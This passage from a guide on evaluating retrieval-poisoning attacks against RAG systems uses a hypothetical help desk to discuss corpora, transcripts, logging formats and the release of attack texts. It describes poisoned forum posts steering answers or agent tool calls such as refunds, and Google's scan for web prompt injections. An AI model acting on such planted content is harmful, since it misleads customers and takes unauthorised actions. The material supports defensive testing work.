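Suppose Halden has 20,000 chunks in 100 clusters and searches the five nearest clusters, so it scores about 1,000 chunks per question. The clustering program starts from random points, so the cluster borders shift whenever Halden rebuilds the index. A poisoned post near a border may be in one of the five clusters after one build and outside them after the next, when it will be missing from the results even though its score would have put it first. In a test with 20 target questions, one such miss lowers r by five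 percentage points.

Smaller variations can occur without a rebuild. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, and the resulting rounding differences can swap the ranks of two chunks with nearly equal scores. This matters only when the swap is between the last chunk that reaches the generator and the first that doesn't.

Fixing the random seed helps, but saving the finished index is safer, because another version of the software may use the same seed differently. Testers should keep approximate search if the live system uses it, since its misses are part of the system's behavior. They can also run an exact search on the same questions to see how often approximate search misses a poisoned document.

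### Comparing results from two corpora

Two teams tested how well a retriever finds PoisonedRAG's false passages when the passages don't begin with the question, and their results seem to conflict.

| | Zou and colleagues | Kumar and Sahaym |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 2,681,468 texts | 24,295 texts |
| Retriever | Contriever | A different encoder |
| Cutoff | Top 5 | Top 10 |
| Measure | Share of retrieved places taken by poisoned passages | Share of poisoned passages retrieved |
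| Result | 48% | 93% |

The different cutoffs and measures could produce much of this gap, so it doesn't show that the passages are about twice as easy to retrieve from a small corpus. Zou and colleagues inserted five texts per question and retrieved five, so 48% is both the share of retrieved texts that were poisoned and the share of poisoned texts that were retrieved. These shares can differ when ten passages are retrieved, as in Kumar and Sahaym's test. If Kumar and Sahaym also inserted five passages per question, retrieving 93% of them would fill an average of 4.65 of the ten places, or about 47%. The two results would then be almost equal as shares of the retrieved passages (48% and 47%), but far apart as shares of the poisoned passages (48% and 93%).

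Corpus size may also have some effect, but it is a poor predictor on its own. Zou and colleagues found that, with the same retriever and cutoff, the injected passages made up 99% of the retrieved results for HotpotQA, which has 5.2 million texts, and 36% for MS-MARCO, which has 8.8 million.

To separate the causes, an evaluator would have to run both retrievers on both corpora with the same questions and save the top ten results each time. Those four runs would be enough, because the evaluator could use the saved lists to compare the cutoffs and the measures. The runs are impossible without copies of both corpora.

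### Benchmarks with a fixed corpus

BrowseComp, the benchmark from which Chen and colleagues built theirs, has agents search the live web for hard-to-find facts. *CAFE* (2026) notes that this reflects realistic browsing but limits controlled and reproducible evaluation. Two teams that test a month apart search different versions of the web, and they can't see how the commercial search engines they use work.

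Chen and colleagues replaced the live web with 100,195 saved documents. They started with BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and had OpenAI's o3 model look for pages that supported each known answer. The model failed on 124 questions, and the team dropped another 137 because it could not download at least one of the pages. Human annotators checked the rest, searched for missing evidence and kept 830. To make the search harder, the team added pages that Google returned for parts of each question.

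The benchmark therefore lost a third of its questions, keeping only those whose evidence the model or the annotators could find and the software could save. Because this selection is not random, accuracy on the remaining questions may differ from accuracy on the full set, even if nothing else changes.

Freezing the document collection lets researchers measure what the retriever contributes. With GPT-5 as the agent, replacing BM25 with an embedding retriever raised accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%. The documents and questions were the same, so they can't explain the difference.

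Chen and colleagues also tested whether 100,195 documents were enough by enlarging the corpus to 9,771,311. (They call this roughly a tenfold increase, but it is nearly a hundredfold.) These are the results for one of the two agents they tested, Qwen3-32B:

| Retriever | Correct answers, original corpus | Correct answers, enlarged corpus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 3.49% | 5.42% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.36% | 7.11% |

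The embedding retriever remained ahead with the larger corpus, but its advantage shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. The team concludes that the larger corpus doesn't change the findings, which is true only of the order of the retrievers.

Adding documents to the corpus does not change the score an embedding retriever gives an existing document for a particular question, so new documents can only push it down the ranking. BM25 scores depend on how rare words are in the corpus, so adding documents can change a poisoned document's score even if nobody has edited it or added anything on its subject.

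Other researchers can now reuse the same documents, but they still choose how to search them. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) compares ordinary retrievers on the released corpus with an agent that searches the files directly, without an index. *CORE* (2026) also tests agents on a version of the benchmark that pairs its questions with the ClimbMix corpus. That version keeps a question only if ClimbMix supports every step needed to answer it. Results that agree across the two corpora are stronger evidence than results that agree across two runs on one corpus.

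The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation series supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes a similar approach. Its 2024 and 2025 RAG tracks used 113,520,750 passages from web documents. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes how the organisers had removed near-duplicates by comparing short overlapping sequences of text. Teams can use any retriever but must identify their evidence by the passages' fixed numbers.

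*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes one task that also fixes the retrieved passages. Every team receives the same ranked list for a question and only writes the answer. A poisoning test could use this design to compare models on s, the attack's success rate once a poisoned document has reached the generator, without any variation in retrieval.

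For 2026, the track switched to ClimbMix and dropped that task, so a team's scores for the two years aren't comparable. Teams can search the new corpus through a shared index instead of building their own, as Irankhah and colleagues did. However, a red team can't simply insert poisoned documents into a shared index. It could score its own texts separately and merge them into the index's results. This is simple with an embedding retriever, but with BM25 the team would also need the word counts for the whole corpus.

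Recording and replaying web pages is a compromise between a fixed corpus and the live web. Software saves each search result and page during the first run and supplies the saved copies in later runs. This works well for a system that sends the same searches every time. An agent that words a search differently in a later run may request a page that the software never saved. Testers then have to count the run as incomplete or let the agent use the live web, and they should report how often this happens.

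### Dated copies of the web

On 23 April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages each. The team chose this archive partly for reproducibility. They searched it for typical phrases, used Google's Gemini model to classify the pages they found, and reviewed the results by hand.

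Because the archive keeps old snapshots, Google could repeat the scan on several of them. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. A scan of the live web in February could not have measured this increase, because many of November's pages would have changed or disappeared.

The 32% increase is hard to interpret. Google gives no counts, so the figure could describe a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also doesn't state whether it adjusted for snapshot size, and growth from 2.5 to 3 billion pages would by itself raise the count by 20%. Outsiders can download the same pages, but they can't reproduce the figure without the full list of phrases, the instructions given to Gemini and the reviewers' decisions.

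The snapshots also leave out much of the web, including most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling. Google had seen prompt injections on social media too but left them for a separate study. The 32% therefore applies mostly to static, public, English-language pages.

Google's scan found that some web pages already contain injections, so testers who use web pages as a clean corpus should search for injections before the clean baseline run. They shouldn't delete every match, because most of Google's first matches were harmless pages, such as research papers and security articles that quote injections as examples.

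### Fixed or live documents

A rate measured on a fixed corpus becomes less relevant as the real corpus changes. The questions and documents may also enter the training data of later models. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, and Chen and colleagues note that training already covers Wikipedia extensively. A model that knows the right answer may be harder to mislead, so a benchmark's attack success rate could fall even if models handle false documents no better.

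Inserting a text directly into a snapshot also skips obstacles that a real attacker faces. Halden's moderators might delete half of the poisoned posts before the software indexes them. If every successful attack depends on a poisoned post, the 23% success rate measured on a snapshot would fall to about 12% on the live forum. A live test would include moderation, but it would also show false return periods to real customers. Testers can avoid misleading customers by sending the posts through the normal moderation process on a private copy of the forum.

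Live tests are better for finding out how large the risk is now, and fixed corpora are better for finding out why it changed. Halden can combine the two by taking a new snapshot for each test and keeping the old one. Suppose the weighted ASR falls from 23% in March to 15% in September, and the testers also run each version of the software on the other month's corpus:

| | March corpus | September corpus |
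|---|---|---|
| March software | 23% | 16% |
| September software | 22% | 15% |

Changing the corpus lowers the ASR by seven points and changing the software lowers it by one. If Halden had tested only the old software on the old corpus and the new software on the new corpus, it might have credited the new model with the whole improvement. The differences still need margins of error, and a one-point drop could easily be due to chance.

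Halden can fill in the whole table only if the March software is still available in September, and a company that rents its models can't guarantee that. If the provider withdraws the embedding model, Halden still has the embeddings of its chunks, but it can't embed a new question or poisoned post to compare with them. If Halden has saved the embeddings of the test questions and poisoned posts, it can at least rerun the retrieval part of the old test.

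### Sharing a corpus that cannot be published

Halden can't put its whole snapshot online. The support tickets contain names and addresses, and customers may hold the copyright to their forum posts. Web corpora raise the same copyright problem on a larger scale, and the rules differ between countries. A customer may also have the right to have a ticket deleted later, which would leave the snapshot incomplete.

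Removing personal details helps, but it changes the text and therefore the embeddings. If Halden plans to share a redacted corpus, it should run the test on that version so that outsiders can check the result using the same documents. The embeddings also need protection, because software can often recover much of a short text from them.

Publishing poisoned texts helps other researchers. Kumar and Sahaym could test filters with and without the question only because Zou and colleagues had released their passages. But published texts can help attackers, and they can end up in later web snapshots, as the quoted injections in Google's scan did. A false answer to an old trivia question does little harm, but a post that still works against a company's help desk should stay private at least until the company has fixed the problem.

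Halden can also release part of the material, or give some people more access than others:

| What Halden provides | What others can do with it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Document identifiers and dates | Find the same public documents | Pages change or disappear |
| Hashes | Check whether their copies are identical | No help without the documents |
| Synthetic substitutes | Run the complete test on invented documents | The success rate may differ |
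| Supervised access | Rerun the test on the real snapshot | Only a few people can take part |

Identifiers work best when an archive keeps the documents they refer to, as TREC's passage numbers do. A web address is less reliable.

Ordinary hashes can reveal private information if the text is short or predictable. Someone who has the hash of a ten-digit phone number can hash all ten billion possibilities and find the match. Halden can prevent this with a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key. Only people with the key can then check a document against the manifest.

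Synthetic tickets should resemble the real ones in length, subject and number of near-duplicates, because these affect retrieval. Halden should run the attack on both the real and synthetic corpora and publish both success rates. If the success rate is 23% on the real corpus and 41% on the synthetic one, outsiders can use the synthetic corpus to check the code, but not to estimate the risk to customers.

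With supervised access, a reviewer works on Halden's computers and takes away only the results. The reviewer has to trust that Halden hasn't replaced the corpus since March with one that gives a better result. If Halden publishes the manifest's hash on the day of the original test, the reviewer can check this by recomputing the hashes from the corpus and comparing the manifest's hash with the published one.

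## Recording and sharing transcripts

A reviewer can use the March snapshot to rerun Halden's test, but the snapshot doesn't contain the answers the help desk gave in March, so Halden also needs transcripts. A transcript records one test run, from the query and retrieved chunks to the answer and verdict. Running each of the 150 questions three times produces 450 transcripts, not counting repeats. They take up a few megabytes as plain text, so storage is no reason to save less.

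### One run, field by field

This invented transcript shows a run with the attack and without the filter. The temperature setting controls how random the model's answers are.

| Field | Entry | Later question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "how long have i got to send a router back" | Does the wording affect the result? |
| Query-set identifier | March set, returns group, question 17 | Which runs belong to the same question, and how much weight does it get? |
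| Attack identifier | Poisoned post 7, false answer "seven days" | Did a few posts cause most of the successes? |
| Attempt number | 1 | What is the rate for one attempt, or for any of several? |
| Retrieved chunks and scores | Poisoned post 7 (0.91), returns policy chunk 1 (0.88), forum post 20881 (0.84); below the cutoff: returns policy chunk 2 (0.83) | Did an attack fail in retrieval or in generation? |
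| Assembled prompt | Full text, as sent | What did the generator receive? |
| Model version and settings | Dated version, temperature 0.7, at most 300 tokens | Did the model change between two tests? |
| Answer | "Some customers mention seven days, but our policy gives you thirty." | Would another judge disagree? |
| Tool calls | None | Did the system do anything besides answer? |
| Judge version and verdict | Substring rule, version 1: success | Which rule produced the published rate? |
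| Errors | One timeout, then a normal answer | Did Halden count a broken run as a failed attack? |
| Snapshot hash | Begins 7be4 | Which corpus did the system search? |

The verdict in this transcript is wrong because the substring rule counted an answer that mentions seven days only to reject it. Halden saved all 450 transcripts, so it can run a better judge on them without using the help desk again. It should store the new verdicts next to the old ones so readers can see how much of any change in the rate comes from the judge.

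Saved responses can also expose mistakes that nobody thought to look for. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a jailbreak study whose judge counted some responses as successes even though they contained only special tokens, such as the end-of-text token. The study's researchers noticed the problem, which a table of verdicts could not have revealed, and filtered those responses out.

The retrieved chunks show why an attack failed. In two other runs, the help desk correctly answered "thirty days". In one, the poisoned post ranked first, but the generator still followed the policy. In the other, the post ranked fourth with a score of 0.83, just behind the third chunk at 0.84, so the generator never received it. The second result is much less reassuring because a slightly better post or a larger k could make the attack succeed. Halden can tell the two cases apart only if it also saves a few chunks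 below the cutoff. If it uses a reranker, it should save the list before and after reranking.

Saving the assembled prompt records exactly what the generator received. Chunk identifiers alone are not enough, because the software may shorten or reorder the chunks, or use a newer version of the company's instruction.

When a system can act, its transcript needs to include tool calls. A poisoned document might get an agent to issue a refund or forward a file while the customer receives a normal answer, and a judge given only that answer would miss the attack. The transcript also needs the query and the results of every search.

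Errors can change the attack success rate (ASR). In Halden's March test, the attack succeeded on 10 of 50 firmware questions. Suppose 5 of the other 40 runs had timed out without an answer. The ASR would be 20% if Halden counted them as failed attacks and 22% if it left them out. If all five would have succeeded without the timeout, the ASR could have been as high as 30%. Retries can also affect the rate, because repeating a run after the model refuses gives the attacker a second attempt, while repeating it after a timeout does not.

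### What a coarser log leaves out

Suppose a team makes ten attempts on each of 20 questions and saves only whether any attempt succeeded for each question. The attack worked at least once on 13 questions, so the any-success rate is 65%. The one-attempt rate could be as low as 6.5% (13/200), if the attack worked once on each of those questions, or as high as 65% (130/200), if it worked every time. No later analysis can narrow this range. If the team had saved all 200 verdicts, anyone could calculate both rates.

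When Chouldechova and colleagues compared jailbreaks, they found that researchers often leave the calculation of success rates out of their published code. They write that mistakes in aggregating or judging results are often infeasible to correct afterwards unless the researchers logged the experiment in great detail. The logged data were insufficient for their own case study, so they ran new experiments. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 model settings, for a total of 240,100 responses from each of two models.

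A complete log of the original experiment would have saved only part of that work. It would have given the one-attempt rate under each setting, which is half of the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to make. It could not have shown what happens when somebody samples 49 times from one setting, because the original team drew only eight responses per setting.

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, show what detailed records make possible. They reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite that releases its results item by item, and compared each item's score with the official one. These were ordinary benchmarks with no attacker, but the causes of disagreement they found could all occur in a poisoning test:

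- On one benchmark, the two runs had no items in common, although both followed the same recipe. A change in the data-processing software had put the rows in a different order.
- On another, the official answers from the Pythia models were empty and had received zero points. In the rerun, the same models gave real, mostly poor answers.
- On a third, about 92% of the scores agreed, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the models' answers.

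Two average scores would have shown only that the results differed. Empty answers would be especially misleading in a poisoning test, because they count as failed attacks and make the system look safer than it is. The team could not always determine the cause of a mismatch, because the official records lacked some details of how the models had run.

### When the model is no longer available

A company that rents its generator can lose the ability to repeat a test when the provider withdraws the model. This has already happened with PoisonedRAG's main experiment, which used PaLM 2. Google shut down the PaLM API on 15 August 2024. The shutdown notice did not apply to Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, but Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* lists the PaLM 2 models for text and chat, text-bison and chat-bison, as retired on 21 April 2025. Google permanently deactivates retired models,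 and requests for them usually return an error. Whichever service Zou and colleagues used, outsiders can no longer use it to rerun the 97% experiment with the original generator.

The time available for a check can be short. Google set the retirement date for both numbered versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly one year after release, and peer review can easily take that long. Google Cloud now also blocks new access to a model a month before its retirement date, so reviewers who haven't used the model before have even less time.

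The model behind a name can also change. Google offers aliases, which are names without a version number that always point to the latest stable version. The alias "gemini-1.5-pro" pointed to version 002 after its release in September 2024, and presumably to version 001 before that. If Halden had recorded only the alias, its tests from June and October 2024 would seem to have used one model when they used two. The transcript should therefore include the full version name that the provider returned and the date.

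With transcripts, outsiders can still investigate a withdrawn model's results. For example, Zhang, Xin and colleagues measured an ASR of 62% for PoisonedRAG, compared with the original 97%. Anyone with PaLM 2's original answers could score them with the newer judge. If the rate stayed near 97%, the judge would not explain the gap. If the two experiments shared some target questions, comparing results on only those would show whether the choice of questions mattered.

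Transcripts don't let anyone ask the withdrawn model a new question, try a better attack on it or repeat a run to see how much its answers vary. Outsiders also can't check that the recorded answers are genuine. Halden can publish a hash of the complete set of transcripts on the day of the test, as it does for the corpus manifest, but that proves only that the transcripts haven't changed since.

Testers can avoid this problem by including a generator with downloadable weights in every test. Zou and colleagues did this with Llama-2 and Vicuna, which don't depend on a provider's schedule. Testers should still record the software that ran the model because, as Batzner and colleagues note, the same weights can give different results with different providers or software versions.

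Withdrawal of the generator also limits artifact review, in which a conference's reviewers check the code and data behind a paper. The reviewers can no longer produce the answers again, but they can recompute the success rate from saved answers. That would catch a mistake in the calculation but not one in how the team ran the system. A badge for the paper would be more informative if it stated which of these checks the reviewers had done.

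### What existing standards and formats cover

Several organisations have proposed ways to report evaluations or store their results. None of the proposals described here was designed specifically for red-teaming RAG systems, so a team that adopts one still has to decide how to record retrieval.

Two government efforts deal with ordinary benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, sought comments until 31 March 2026 on the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the project is meant to support valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-team testing from its best-practice document,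 even tests that can be automated, such as checking whether a model refuses.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. It covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Several criteria would also suit a poisoning test: the exact model version, the protections active during the test, the number of items and runs, the margin of error, and whether anyone compared an automatic judge with human graders. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to matter for red-teaming, but warn that the checklist is not sufficient for it.

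STREAM covers the contents of a report, so it doesn't require a transcript of every run. It calls for at least one example item with an answer, and for a statement of whether the example is typical. A report could therefore meet every criterion without giving outsiders enough information to recalculate any of its rates.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, comes much closer to Halden's transcript. It automatically writes a log for every evaluation. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the fields for the whole evaluation include the model, its settings, the software package versions and the version of the test code, with a warning if the code had changed since that version was saved. Each run has an identifier, a repetition number, the input, the target answer, the messages, the output, any scores and any errors, including those that led to a retry.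 The log also records when a fallback model took over a request, which testers would miss if they recorded only the model they had requested.

The format keeps each repetition's score as well as the combined score, so others can later combine the individual scores differently. If a tester corrects a score, the log keeps the earlier value.

Inspect's run logs have no dedicated field for retrieved chunks. Testers can put them in the general metadata field, but then each team will name and arrange them in its own way. If retrieval happens inside the help desk and Inspect only sends questions from outside, the log will contain only the question and the answer. Halden would have to make its help desk return the chunk identifiers, their scores and the assembled prompt with every answer.

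By default, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. Testers can choose to save them for every call, and the log keeps the messages either way. The full record is worth the extra space for a security test that somebody may want to reexamine years later.

*Every Eval Ever* is a common format for evaluation results from many sources. Its public repository held more than 200,000 summary results by 4 May 2026. The format requires only its own version number, an identifier, the time of collection, the source, the model and the results. It also has a field for whether the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor ran the evaluation. Prompts, answers and tool calls from individual runs go in a separate, optional file.

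Batzner and colleagues kept the requirements low so that the repository could accept existing results, but many records lack the information needed to compare them. On average across 31 source formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature. The service that ran the model was unknown or missing in 98% of all rows. Such gaps can matter because differences in test setup can change scores. For example, one version of Llama had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge benchmark because the testers used different evaluation software.

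| | Status | Record of each run | Retrieved documents | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Proposed checklist, version 1 | Not required, apart from one example | No criterion | A later paper applies it to recent model reports |
| Inspect logs | Format of working software | Written automatically | No separate field, but metadata can hold them | Other tools import the logs |
| Every Eval Ever | Shared format with a public repository | Optional file | Can appear in saved prompts or tool calls | Over 200,000 summary results |

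The paper in the first row is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The tools in the second row include a converter to the *Every Eval Ever* format and Docent, transcript-analysis software from the research organisation Transluce. This evidence shows that people use the standard and the formats, but not that they use them for poisoning tests.

Halden's simplest choice is probably to keep Inspect's format and add a fixed set of retrieval fields: each chunk's identifier, rank and score, whether it was poisoned, and whether it reached the generator. Unlike a public repository, Halden controls how its testers work, so it can reject any transcript that lacks these fields.

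### The case for releasing everything, and the risks

The best argument for publishing complete transcripts is that outsiders can ask questions the testers didn't foresee. Batzner and colleagues could find the empty answers because HELM had released its results item by item, long before anyone suspected a problem. A company also has an interest in a low attack success rate, and readers have more reason to believe a figure they can recalculate. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several AI developers already share many details with selected organisations, such as national safety institutes, and argues that a wider pool of reviewers could improve the methods. It adds that testers sometimes work under severe time pressure before a release, which makes mistakes more likely.

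Publishing complete transcripts carries the same risks as publishing the corpus, because the prompts contain attack texts and may contain customers' support tickets, even when the question was unrelated to those tickets. Transcripts also reveal each test question, its correct answer and the attacker's false answer.

That last problem, benchmark leakage, can make later tests misleading. A model trained on the published transcripts may have learned the answers, and a filter's developer may have tuned it to the published posts. Halden can check for this by releasing half of its questions and keeping the rest private. Suppose that a year later the attack success rate is 9% on the published half and 22% on the private half. If the two halves had similar rates in March and the gap is too large to be chance, the published half has probably lost much of its value as a test, and only the 22% measures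 how well the system handles unfamiliar questions.

These risks don't apply equally to every field. Identifiers, attempt numbers, chunk ranks, verdicts and errors contain no customer's words and no attack text. With them, outsiders can recalculate the ASR by any method of counting, compare two systems question by question, and separate failures of retrieval from failures of generation. They need the text mainly to check the judge and to look for unexpected problems. Halden can therefore release different parts to different people:

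| Who gets access | What they receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Identifiers, attempt numbers, ranks of poisoned and clean chunks, verdicts, errors | The rates and their margins of error |
| Researchers who sign an agreement | The same, with redacted queries and answers | The judge's verdicts |
| An independent auditor | Complete transcripts, with prompts and attack texts | Whether the other two versions are accurate |

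Even the first version can help an attacker slightly, since it shows that the system is weakest on questions about returns. Halden could withhold it until the company has dealt with that weakness.

### Redaction, delay and audit

Redaction works best when readers can tell what is missing. McCaslin and colleagues black out the dangerous passages in an example answer about modifying a pathogen, but note the number of steps removed and their approximate length so that readers can still judge how detailed the answer was. In Halden's transcripts, every mention of a given customer should get the same label, such as "Customer 12", so that readers can follow who wrote what.

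Redacting text can also change a verdict. If Halden blacks out the false refund number in an answer, a second judge can't tell whether the attack succeeded. Halden should run its judge on both the original and the redacted answers and report how often the verdicts differ. If the verdicts differ on 2% of answers, researchers can use the redacted version with little worry, but at 20% they would need the originals.

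Delayed release suits attacks that exploit a weakness the company can fix. Halden could publish its poisoned posts six months after the test, or earlier if a new test shows that they no longer work. It should announce the latest date in advance, since a company that waits for a complete fix may never publish. The delay doesn't help with personal data, which will be just as sensitive six months later. It also does little to protect operators of similar systems who haven't fixed the weakness by then, so Halden should warn the ones it knows of before it publishes.

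McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving details that should stay private to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. Under STREAM, a company that does this doesn't lose marks for leaving out sensitive information. The value of the statement depends on what the auditor did. For example, a statement that the auditor drew 60 transcripts at random, judged them itself and agreed with 57 of the verdicts is much stronger than a statement that it received the transcripts. The auditor should also have access to the attacks judged to have failed, because any successes the judge missed make the system look safer than it is.

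Companies may prefer to publish a few examples instead. These show what a successful attack looks like, but readers can learn almost nothing from hand-picked examples about the success rate or the judge's accuracy. In Halden's March test, the judge counted 45 successful attacks. Suppose it was wrong about 9 of them. Halden could easily choose five transcripts with clearly correct verdicts, without meaning to mislead, because clear cases make better illustrations. Five transcripts drawn at random would include at least one mistake 69% of the time, and fifteen would do so 98% of the time.

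Someone other than Halden has to draw the sample of transcripts, because Halden could otherwise keep drawing until it got a sample without mistakes. Halden can number its transcripts, publish the hash of the full set, and only then let the auditor choose the numbers.
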